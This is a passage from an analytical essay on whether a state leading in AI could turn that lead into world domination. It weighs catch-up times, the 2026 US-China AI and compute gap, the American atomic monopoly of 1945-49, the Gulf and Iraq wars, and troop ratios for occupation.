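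Suppose the leader produces 12 innovations a year and each of nine rivals produces 10. Together, the rivals innovate more than seven times as fast as the leader. The table shows where they stand after five years. Catch-up time is how long the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present total.

| Who hoards | Leader's total | Nearest rival's total | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hoards everything | 60 | 50 | 12 months |
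| Everyone publishes half | 285 | 280 | about 5 weeks |
| Only the leader hoards | 510 | 450 | 8 months |
| Everyone hoards, but two rivals pool their work | 60 | 100 | none; the pair is ahead |

The model supports Kokotajlo's main point, because the leader gets ahead without out-innovating everyone else combined. However, its lead may amount to very little time, since a large public pool of innovations lets followers advance almost as fast. With complete secrecy, the leader would have to work 60% faster than its closest rival to build a three-year lead in five years, but only 6% faster to build a lead of 0.3 years in the same period.

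Kokotajlo adds that innovations speed up further innovation, which would rapidly widen the gap. Compounding does widen the gap in capability, but it does not by itself lengthen the lead in time. If two projects follow the same growth path and one started six months earlier, the second stays six months behind however steep the path becomes. To extend its lead, the first project needs something the second lacks, such as more computing power.

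Just two rivals can overturn the result by pooling their work, the same problem Qin faced. Kokotajlo expects such coalitions to be hard to form in AI, because the research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also points out that a successful coalition is in effect one more project and could gain the decisive advantage itself. A single state trying to dominate the others would still have failed in that case.

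### Leaks, factories and rivals close behind

Kokotajlo's argument depends on leaks staying slow while research speeds up. He thinks they would, since spies and disloyal employees would still be human. He recalls that England tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed, but he considers a whole economy far leakier than an AI project. As an example more favorable to hoarding, he notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

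Slater needed more than a year to turn what he remembered into a working mill, whereas a stolen AI model works at once. Companies also give their models away. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is about the lead that Kokotajlo requires if progress runs 100 times faster.

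Leaders can publish less to keep their capabilities from spreading. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the AI race, describes American companies trying to do this, which would force followers to rely on their own computing power, data and training methods. AI might also help defenders secure their systems, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether it will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace. A thief would still need chips and, they add, the skill to run and improve what it steals.

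Manufacturing is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument. A Germany sent back from 1939 would have brought its tanks, aircraft and trained crews, but an AI laboratory four months ahead would still have to get its designs built. Suppose the leader builds 1,000 advanced drones a month and its rival starts building equally good ones at the same rate four months later. After six months the leader has 6,000 drones to its rival's 2,000, a ratio of 3 to 1. After two years it has 24,000 to 20,000, a ratio of only 1.2 to 1. The leader would therefore have to attack in the first few months, with whatever it had built by then.

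If AI and robots sped up construction as much as research, a state could build in four months what used to take decades, and the objection would fail. The objection already doesn't apply to cyberattacks, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Most other weapons depend on mines, power stations and factories, which would have to speed up too, and armies would have to train with equipment that kept changing.

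Rivals that are only slightly behind might also defend themselves adequately, as France could against Britain. They can reduce the leader's advantage directly, too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that sees the leader about to gain a decisive advantage to consider sabotage or missile strikes on the leader's datacentres, either of which could stop work there almost immediately. Nineteenth-century France had no comparable way to halt British industry.

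### The American lead over China in 2026

The United States leads in AI and China is second, but estimates of the distance vary with the test.

| Date | Estimate of the gap |
|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| April 2026 | 2.7% between the two countries' top models |
| Spring 2026 | About eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July 2026 | 32.2% for Kimi K3 on a cyberattack test, against 76.2% for top American models |
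| October 2026 | About six months |
| November 2026 | Six to nine months |
| December 2026 | A score of 47 for the best Chinese model, against 65 for the best American one |

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. Caixin Global (2026) took the 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index and reported that the gap had largely closed. The eight-month estimate, made at about the same time, comes from CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, might have erased an expected lead of 6 to 12 months. A week later, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported the British and American test on which the model did less than half as well as its rivals.

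The October estimate is from Jake Sullivan, a former American national security adviser, in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The November one is from the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. 祁 explains that part of the December gap comes from harder and less public tasks that Artificial Analysis, the company that keeps the ranking, added to its tests in late October. A Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world fell sharply, and the best Chinese model is now twelfth. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed a difference that did not show up in the old ones.

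On hacking, however, the gap again looks short. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, finds that a Chinese model released in October matches an American one from June on three simulated networks. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

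Six to nine months is a reasonable summary of the lead. Kokotajlo's rule multiplies a lead by how many times faster AI advances than industry did. Under that rule, this lead would equal 30 years of industrial-age progress only if AI were advancing 40 to 60 times as fast. At 10 times the speed, it would equal five to seven and a half years. Kokotajlo writes in his essay that a six-month lead would be like 15 to 150 years, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, half a year equals 5 to 50 years.

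The gap in computing power is far larger. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of what was added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the power but 18% of the chips, because its chips are weaker. Epoch AI also counts who owns the leading chips, and Chinese companies had just over 5% of that total at the end of 2025. Chinese state media report a much narrower gap, but for computing of all kinds. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes an engineer who puts China's share at 21% and the United States' at 46%.

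China will find it hard to close the gap in AI chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Advanced chips fit Gilli and Gilli's account of technology that is hard to copy, though trained models do not. Smuggling helps China somewhat. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching the country through Malaysia.

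Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that this advantage of about 9 to 1 in computing power matters more than a few months of research. A country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers for the economy and, if necessary, the army. If the United States could run the 50 million geniuses in Amodei's essay, China would have about 5.6 million, even if its models were equally good.

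Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not, because several competing companies share the American total. A company with a fifth of American capacity would have only 1.8 times as much as all of China. If a US government escaped its legal checks and seized the datacentres, it would control roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power. On current figures, an authoritarian United States would therefore have a larger lead than any other authoritarian state.

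Even that state would depend on other countries. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, and *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Nvidia needs critical minerals from China. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States. Other countries could exploit such dependencies against a leading state they feared, provided they acted before it built replacements.

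### Can an autocracy gain a lead and keep it?

Scholars long doubted that authoritarian states could lead in technology. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler's tight control stifles innovation but loosening it risks the ruler's overthrow. In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), Jennifer Lind argues that China escaped this dilemma by keeping firm political control while investing in education, courting foreign investors and letting scientists and businesspeople travel. It also tolerated private companies under party supervision, and it slowed or drowned out unwelcome information as well as banning it. Lind points to Chinese strength in electric vehicles, drones and telecommunications, and to China's entry into the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025.

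In some fields repression can even increase innovation. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), matched records of unrest in Chinese localities with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after protests, and the purchases made later protests less likely. Companies that won contracts then wrote about 50% more software, including products for ordinary customers, probably in part because police work gave them huge collections of images for training their systems. But facial recognition is an unusually favourable case because the police are a natural customer for it, so the finding does not show that repression would help anyone design a better chip.

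Lind's evidence is also mostly about catching up. Foreign investment, study abroad and access to research networks bring in what others already know, and a state that already leads has less to learn from abroad. A leader that wanted to keep its innovations to itself would have to restrict travel, publication and foreign partnerships, the freedoms Lind credits for China's rise. Lind also acknowledges critics who say that Chinese innovation has yet to raise productivity.

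Repression can drive out the people a state needs most. In its first years in power, the Nazi government forced out about one in seven of Germany's academic physicists, including several Nobel laureates. Some of those forced out later worked on the American atomic bomb. Wang finds that Chinese AI researchers still move to the United States for higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations reports that more of the world's top AI researchers now work for Chinese organisations (37%) than for American ones (32%), and that if the trend continues, those based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one in 2028. An American autocracy might lose talent faster than China does, because so many of its researchers came from abroad and could leave.

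Fear also distorts what rulers hear. In 1958 Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took its share based on the false reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. AI could give a ruler better information by reading satellite images and sensors without relying on nervous subordinates. But people would still choose what the systems measured, and a laboratory director who feared punishment might exaggerate how far ahead the country was. A ruler deciding whether to risk a war could then overestimate the lead by a few months, which could be as long as the lead itself.

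## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had used two on Japan. Neither Qin nor industrial Britain ever had such an advantage over another great power. Yet in those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

### Few bombs and few ways to deliver them

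Hardly anyone in Washington knew how many atomic bombs the country had. Phillip Meilinger recounts in *Independence Mixed with Challenges* (2012) that President Harry Truman had his first briefing on the stockpile in September 1946. When a general asked for the number in 1947, Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, replied that he forced himself to forget it. In early 1946, military planners without access to the figure proposed to devastate 20 Soviet cities with 196 bombs, when the country had nine at most.

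Two sets of figures are now public. The lower counts below come from the Department of Energy, and the higher ones come from *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group. The lower counts for 1947 and 1948 match the totals Meilinger reports for 30 June, so the higher series probably gives year-end totals. The last column compares the lower count with the 133 bombs that the American war plan of early 1949 required.

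| Year | Lower count | Higher count | Lower count as a share of 133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 2% |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 7% |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 10% |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 38% |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 128% |

On either count, the United States did not have enough bombs for its own plan until 1949, the last year of the monopoly.

Delivering the bombs was just as difficult. Jacob Battle, in a West Point report, counts only 22 bombers able to carry atomic weapons in 1947. In January 1948 the air force had six trained atomic crews. A team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb, and when tension over Berlin rose that March, the only such team was in the Pacific preparing for tests. George Kenney, who commanded the bombers, wanted 200 bombs delivered at once, but Meilinger doubts that 20 could have been ready within 30 days.

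The crews were also badly trained. They practised from 15,000 feet, far below combat altitude, and used reflectors to make their targets show up on radar. The aviator Charles Lindbergh inspected them in 1948 and judged the average pilot less skilled than an airline pilot. The air force replaced Kenney with Curtis LeMay that autumn. By January 1949 it had more than 120 suitable bombers and, according to Weapons and Warfare, six assembly teams.

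### What the planners expected

American war planners in these years assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. An early plan, code-named Pincher, listed 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites against 17 Allied divisions. The Allies were outnumbered nearly 12 to 1, so under the square law each Allied division would have had to be worth about 134 enemy divisions. *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002) reports that planners thought Soviet troops could reach the Rhine within a day. Historians have since argued that many of the Soviet divisions were far below full strength, but American leaders based their decisions on the higher estimate.

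Under Halfmoon, the American war plan of mid-1948, Allied troops would leave continental Europe through French and Italian ports. Bombers based in Britain, the Middle East and Okinawa would begin an atomic offensive on the fifteenth day of the war, and an invasion to retake Europe would follow at an unspecified date. Halfmoon's successor, Trojan, assigned 133 bombs to 70 cities, with eight for Moscow and seven for Leningrad. Trojan's text assumes a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States, though some writers have described it as a plan for a surprise attack.

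A committee of six officers from the army, navy and air force then studied whether the bombing would work. Its report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), assumed that every bomb would reach its target. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths, 4 million other casualties and a temporary loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet government to surrender or lose control of its people, and it thought the bombing would make most of them more willing to fight. It also did not expect the attack to seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East.

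Those figures average about 20,000 deaths per bomb. At that rate, the 13 bombs of mid-1947 would have killed about 260,000 people and the 50 of mid-1948 about a million. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing more than 20 million people. Killing another 20 million would have taken around 1,000 bombs, and the United States did not have that many until about 1952.

Fuel was the Soviet weak point. The committee estimated at least a 70% chance that bombing would wreck three quarters of Soviet oil refining and all production of high-octane aviation fuel. That loss would have slowed the Soviet offensive as stocks ran out. The committee called the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly to the Soviet war economy, and urged its early use if war came. Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, complained that the committee had still underrated the shock of atomic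 bombing. But a study finished in January 1950 projected that the air force would lose 30 to 50% of its bombers carrying out the next plan.

The monopoly therefore probably gave the United States a way to win a long war, but only after the Soviet army had overrun most of Western Europe. Bombing could not reliably have preserved the monopoly. Planners had reserved some bombs for Soviet atomic plants, but Harmon and colleagues found that too little was known about the plants to assign any bombs to them.

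The bomb was not much more useful as a threat. When the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the same type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima. These ones could not carry atomic weapons, and Truman refused to hand any atomic bombs over to the air force. American and British aircraft supplied the city until the Soviet Union reopened the roads and railways in May 1949. Fear of the bomb may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting at the airlift, but it did not prevent the blockade.

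### The Baruch Plan and Russell's ultimatum

The United States offered to give up its monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. The United States would surrender its bombs in stages once the controls worked, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, but American officials would not disarm before controls were in place. The Soviet Union also rejected the inspections and the loss of its veto. Its leaders had some reason for suspicion, since the plan would have halted their research while Americans kept the knowledge of how to build a bomb.

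In *The Bomb and Civilization*, an article he was writing when he heard about Nagasaki, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945) suggested that a more imperialistic America could use its temporary superiority to disarm every country outside its own alliance, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. He feared that respect for international justice would hold the United States back. Hayhurst (1991) finds at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to sign the Baruch Plan.

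Scholars still disagree about whether Russell was advocating preventive war, meaning an attack on a rival before it grows stronger. Blitz thinks he was not, arguing in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* that Russell proposed a conditional threat to avoid war. Critics reply that he meant the West to attack if the Soviet Union refused. He suggested telling its leaders that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." In public he said he expected them to give in, but in a private letter of 1948 he doubted they would yield without a war.

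Russell's later accounts added to the confusion. In a 1959 BBC interview described in The Spectator (1996), John Freeman asked him whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia. Russell answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." Blitz considers some of his later statements inaccurate.

The distinction matters little in practice, because a threat of war works only if the government making it is prepared to fight. Russell's ultimatum also assumed a strength that the United States did not have. When Baruch presented his plan in the summer of 1946, the United States had about nine atomic bombs.

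### Why Washington refused

Some American officials wanted a preventive war too. The best-known appeal came on 25 August 1950, a year after the monopoly had ended, when Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech praising the American revolutionaries as "aggressors for freedom" and arguing for attacking first (quoted in Pace, *What Are We Waiting For?*). A week later, Truman (1950) said on the radio that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries".

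The government had already set out its reasons in a secret strategy paper, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* of April 1950. *NSC 68* estimated that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet leadership surrender, and that Soviet armies could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. It predicted that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, as would even more people in Western Europe, especially after a Soviet occupation, and that the victors would then struggle to build a stable international order. It also stated that the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to extract agreements.

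The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) makes the broader claim that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe. But most of those presidents faced an opponent that could strike back with nuclear weapons, so their caution is weak evidence of how a leader would act against an opponent that could not.

### The end of the monopoly

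American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1947 the military's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that the Soviet Union would need another 10 to 15 years to build a bomb. The air force dissented, expecting one by 1952 and perhaps as early as 1949. A 1948 war plan for a conflict in 1952 still assumed that the Soviet Union would have no atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

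Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. They spent most of the remaining time finding uranium and building reactors and processing plants, for which Stalin provided huge resources and prison labour.

The faulty forecasts probably also affected policy. A government that expects its lead to last ten years sees little reason to exploit it in the fourth year. A state that leads in AI could make the same mistake, or it could wrongly believe that its lead was about to disappear and rush into a war.

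### Orwell's forecast

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, Orwell said little about the American monopoly because he expected the Soviet Union to have the bomb within a few years. He focused on how hard the bomb was to make. He argued that cheap, simple weapons such as muskets favour ordinary people, while expensive ones such as tanks and battleships favour powerful states. Since the bomb seemed to need an industrial effort that only three or four countries could manage, he expected two or three "monstrous super-states" to divide the world. Unable to conquer one another, they would tacitly agree not to use the bomb against each other and would go on ruling their own subjects in a "peace that is no peace".

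Orwell was largely right about the great powers, which have not fought a world war since, but too gloomy about everyone else. Dozens of colonies won independence in the next thirty years, several by fighting with rifles, and some fairly poor countries eventually built nuclear weapons. Advanced AI doesn't fit his rule neatly, because a leading model is very expensive to train but cheap to copy.

### Being able to dominate and choosing to

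The American record cannot show whether a state would use a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States never had one. It could destroy cities, but it could not disarm the Soviet Union or protect Western Europe.

But the United States lacked the means to dominate partly because its leaders were not trying to. By the National Security Council's figures, the American economy in 1949 was nearly four times the size of the Soviet one, but the United States spent only 6% of its output on the military, compared with the Soviet Union's 14%. When the service chiefs put their minimum needs at $30 billion, Truman insisted on $15 billion. After the Korean War began, the American stockpile grew from 299 bombs in 1950 to 841 in 1952. A ruler bent on conquest in 1945 would have kept the wartime army in Europe and built bombs as fast as possible.

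An authoritarian state with an atomic monopoly in 1946 would have faced the same practical obstacles as the United States, including too few bombs, a huge Soviet army and no idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. It would have worried much less about voters, allied opinion or the morality of a surprise attack. A large enough lead in AI could remove many of the practical obstacles, leaving mainly the moral and political ones, which are weakest in a techno-authoritarian state.

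A ruler's decision to attack depends heavily on the odds of success. Suppose the ruler values the present situation at 1, ruin at 0 and world dominance at *D*. If failure means ruin, attacking is better than waiting when the probability of success is greater than 1/*D*. A ruler who considers dominance 25% better than the present therefore needs an 80% chance of success. If rivals are catching up and waiting carries a 30% risk of ruin, waiting is worth only 0.7 and the threshold falls to 56%. If success is certain and comes without losses, any preference for dominance is enough to favor attacking.

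In *China Derangement Syndrome*, a reader of Panickssery applies this reasoning to China. If China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world easily and with very little risk, the reader writes, "obviously they would do so." That follows only if China's leaders would rather rule the world than leave it alone, which Panickssery doubts.

Panickssery accuses Americans of confusing a regime that wants to protect itself with one that wants to overthrow others. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. China has one mutual-defence treaty and spends 1.7% of its output on its military, half the American share. It has settled most of its land borders by compromise, often accepting the smaller part of the disputed territory. Panickssery cites Henry Kissinger's view that Americans feel obliged to spread their values abroad, whereas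 China does not try to convert anyone.

This is reasonable evidence that China's leaders have no present plan for world conquest, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a monopoly. Panickssery claims that China has never attacked a country it did not border, but a Chinese fleet fought a war in Sri Lanka in the early fifteenth century. Since 1950 China has also fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, and it claims Taiwan. Attacking only neighbours does not prove modest aims, since Qin conquered all the rival Chinese states that way. A state that cannot fight overseas will also look peaceful there, whatever its leaders want. Panickssery concedes that a European in 1895 could have dismissed the United States as harmless for similar reasons. In 1898 the United States took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain.

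A government could also come to dominate others without wanting to rule them. Russell wanted to prevent atomic war, but doing so by force would have meant inspecting Soviet laboratories and factories indefinitely, and attacking if the Soviet government refused. A Chinese or American government that feared a rival's superintelligence could likewise demand control over every large datacentre in the world for its own safety.

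A new ruler can also have different intentions, and a lasting monopoly would pass to successors whom nobody can assess today. If each of five successive rulers had a one-in-ten chance of wanting conquest, the chance that at least one would want it would be 41%.

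## Iraq in 1991 and 2003: winning battles and ruling a country

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Saddam Hussein's Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks. In 2003 the United States took Baghdad in three weeks, then spent more than eight years trying to pacify Iraq. A state that wanted to govern the world would need to be good at both defeating armies and controlling the countries it conquered, and AI might help much more with one than with the other.

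### Losses in 1991

Before the 1991 war, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council predicted 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded, according to a magazine report cited in the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016). Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) puts the Coalition's deaths at 240 out of 795,000 troops. That rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, and even the closest published forecast of losses was three times too high.

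Iraqi numbers are much less certain. American commanders said 545,000 Iraqi troops were in and around Kuwait, but *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller, 1995) cites an air force survey that put the figure at no more than 336,000. A congressional report estimated that only 183,000 were left when the ground attack began. Many soldiers had gone home on leave and never come back. *The Wages of War* (Conetta, 2003) estimates that 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi soldiers died, about 40% of them in ground fighting. Those totals give an exchange ratio between 83 and 108. Mueller thinks a few thousand at most died. With 3,000 deaths, the ratio would be about 12.

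The vehicle count is more reliable. VII Corps, the Coalition's main armoured force, destroyed up to 2,574 tanks and troop carriers and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, a ratio of about 71 to 1. At the Battle of 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force. They destroyed 113 vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. That result implies a quality advantage of 113 under the linear law and about 95 under the square law, both more than ten times the limit of 9 to 1 that RAND suspected.

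### Technology or Iraqi mistakes?

Biddle found evidence that fit poorly with most accounts of the victory, which credited American technology: precision bombs, thermal sights that worked through sandstorms, and tank guns that outranged anything Iraq had. The Marines fought mostly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, yet they lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the latest tanks almost always lost mock battles to a resident team that simulated Soviet-built T-72s.

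Mueller argues that the Iraqis had little intention of fighting and that their morale had collapsed before the bombing began. His argument fits the conscripts on the border, who surrendered in large numbers, but fits the Republican Guard less well. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks fought back after the bombing, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. At 73 Easting, Iraqi soldiers kept shooting as American tanks passed within a few hundred metres, and counterattacked after dark.

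Biddle argues that new technology made old mistakes far more damaging. The Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could be seen from thousands of metres away and did not stop modern shells. The Guard's forward posts also failed to warn the main force of the attack. Weeks of bombing had taught crews to stay out of their vehicles, so when the first shells landed, many ran for the air-raid shelters instead of their tanks.

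Analysts had rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation, which let Biddle correct these errors or remove American advantages separately.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions, no warning | 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | about 2 |
| Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
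| Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | almost 50 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions, no warning | 16 |
| Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | 40 |
| Both, but a strung-out attack | Poor positions, no warning | more than 25 |

When the simulation included both errors, the Americans destroyed 86 vehicles and lost 2, a ratio of 43. With the same weapons but neither error, they destroyed about 30 and lost almost 50, a ratio of 0.6.

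However, the standard for an error-free defence was extremely high. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, a later reply to critics, Biddle (1997) explains that the simulation gave the Iraqis American-level skill in everything except the errors he added. A single remaining error was enough to restore the rout, and most armies would make at least one. Biddle's theory therefore suggests that only a few very good armies could avoid a similar defeat.

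Daryl Press, one of the critics, thought either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough to win. He pointed to Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines beat an Iraqi attack without loss, and to Wadi Al Batin, where American tanks won at close range. Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between 4 and 11 hits in total, so the battle could not show what skilled gunners would have done. Biddle also accused Press of changing the question from why the Coalition lost so few people to why it won easily. Press may be right about the question that matters for conquest, since an aggressor could take ten times the Coalition's losses and still win.

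Biddle concluded that technology acts as a "wedge" that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. If so, a coalition of the rest of the world would be weaker than its equipment suggests, because many of its members would fight as badly as Iraq did. The leading state's hardest opponents would be the few members with skilled armies. AI could change which armies those are. An attacker might use AI to exploit errors faster than any human staff could, but a fairly ordinary AI adviser could also help a defending brigade avoid errors, for example by advising it to dig in and to treat a silent observation post as a warning. Biddle acknowledged that future weapons might overturn his conclusions.

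### Why some dictators' armies fight badly

Saddam had reasons to keep his army less capable, because officers who can plan a complex attack, trust one another and act without waiting for orders can also plan a coup. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, describes four ways in which rulers protect themselves from coups. They promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, keep command in their own hands while dividing it among rivals, and stop units from sharing information. All four also make it harder for the army to fight a modern battle.

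Dictatorship does not always have this effect. North and South Vietnam were both autocracies, with similar populations and levels of development, but the North's leaders promoted officers and trained troops for war, while the South's mostly did so to prevent coups. The South exempted its 1st Division from these coup precautions, and that division fought about as well as the northerners. Saddam's own army improved late in its war with Iran, and in 1988 it retook the Faw peninsula in about two days. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the improvement to Saddam's view of the threats he faced. After the ceasefire, Saddam sidelined several of the generals who had won these late battles.

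An army that fights wars badly can still suppress revolts at home. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, rebels took most of the country's provinces. The surviving Republican Guard units retook them within weeks, and Saddam ruled for another twelve years.

Autonomous weapons might spare a ruler this trade-off, because drones have no loyalties or grievances of their own. But whoever controls their software could turn all of them against the ruler at once. A ruler who feared this would probably let very few people control the software, and commanders would again be unable to act on their own.

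Democracies have won most of their wars, but scholars disagree about whether democracy is the reason. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, find that democracies win about 80% of the wars they fight. Scholars who credit democracy argue that elected leaders start only wars they expect to win, and that democracies have richer economies, better allies and more willing soldiers. Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, repeated two such counts and found that democracies won 82% of their wars and that the more democratic side won 71% of wars. But he objects that the data treat the Second World War as a single democratic victory, although Germany beat a slightly stronger group of mostly democratic opponents in 1940 and the Soviet Union later did much of the fighting. In other cases the democracy was far more powerful than its opponent. Desch also cites a finding that the stronger side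 won nearly 71% of wars between states from 1800 to 1998, so democracy predicts victory no better than strength does.

The debate gives little reason to expect that a techno-authoritarian state would defeat itself. The best evidence concerns particular habits, such as promoting cronies, that a determined autocrat can drop. An autocrat planning to conquer foreign countries would have more reason to drop them than one who mainly feared a coup.

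### From Baghdad to insurgency

The second war began on 20 March 2003, when fewer than 200,000 American, British and Australian ground troops invaded a country of about 25 million. Baghdad fell on 9 April. By 1 May, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat, about 140 Americans had died. By the end of 2011, when the United States completed its withdrawal, close to 4,500 had, so about 97% of American deaths came after the conquest. CSBA's *Iraq Invasion, Occupation Forged New US War Strategy* gives estimates of nearly 200,000 dead in all and a cost of about two trillion dollars.

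A small force had also won quickly in Afghanistan in 2001. According to Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003), 300 American special forces troops, with air support and Afghan allies, brought down the Taliban. By mid-2003 the United States and its allies had 15,000 soldiers there, 50 times as many, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

The occupiers also dismissed the people who might have kept order. In May 2003 they dissolved the Iraqi armed forces, which had about 385,000 members on paper, and barred senior members of Saddam's party from public jobs. Looters had already stripped the ministries and the arms depots. Former soldiers, Sunni nationalists, foreign jihadists and Shia militias soon had weapons, training and a grievance. Their roadside bombs were cheap, and when American engineers learned to jam the radio triggers, the bombers switched to wires and pressure plates.

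Violence fell sharply from late 2007. The United States had sent about 30,000 more troops and had begun paying about 100,000 Iraqis, many of them former insurgents, to guard their own neighbourhoods. Historians still argue about which mattered more. Iraq's elected government then filled senior army posts with loyalists, much as Saddam had. In June 2014 at most a few thousand fighters from Islamic State, a jihadist group, took Mosul, Iraq's second city, after its much larger garrison fled.

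### Twenty per thousand

Quinlivan (1995) argues in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* that the size of an occupying force should depend much more on the number of inhabitants than on the number of guerrillas, because most of the force's work is protecting and controlling the inhabitants. Britain had about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya in 1952 and again in Northern Ireland. The United States needed only 2.2 per 1,000 to police its zone of occupied Germany, where organised resistance had ended, and 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965.

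The table applies these ratios to Iraq in 2003 and to a hypothetical attempt by China or the United States to occupy the rest of the world. The last row uses a higher density that later research associates with a better chance of success.

| Security personnel per 1,000 | Iraq | World outside China (6.9 billion) | World outside the US (7.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 55,000 | 15 million | 17 million |
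| 6.6 | 165,000 | 46 million | 52 million |
| 20 | 500,000 | 138 million | 158 million |
| 40 | 1 million | 276 million | 316 million |

At 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, occupying the rest of the world would take nearly a fifth of China's workforce, or almost as many people as the United States has in work. Quinlivan calculates that if troops serve six-month tours with a year at home between them, only a third of a force can be deployed at once, so an occupier relying on its own soldiers would need three times these numbers.

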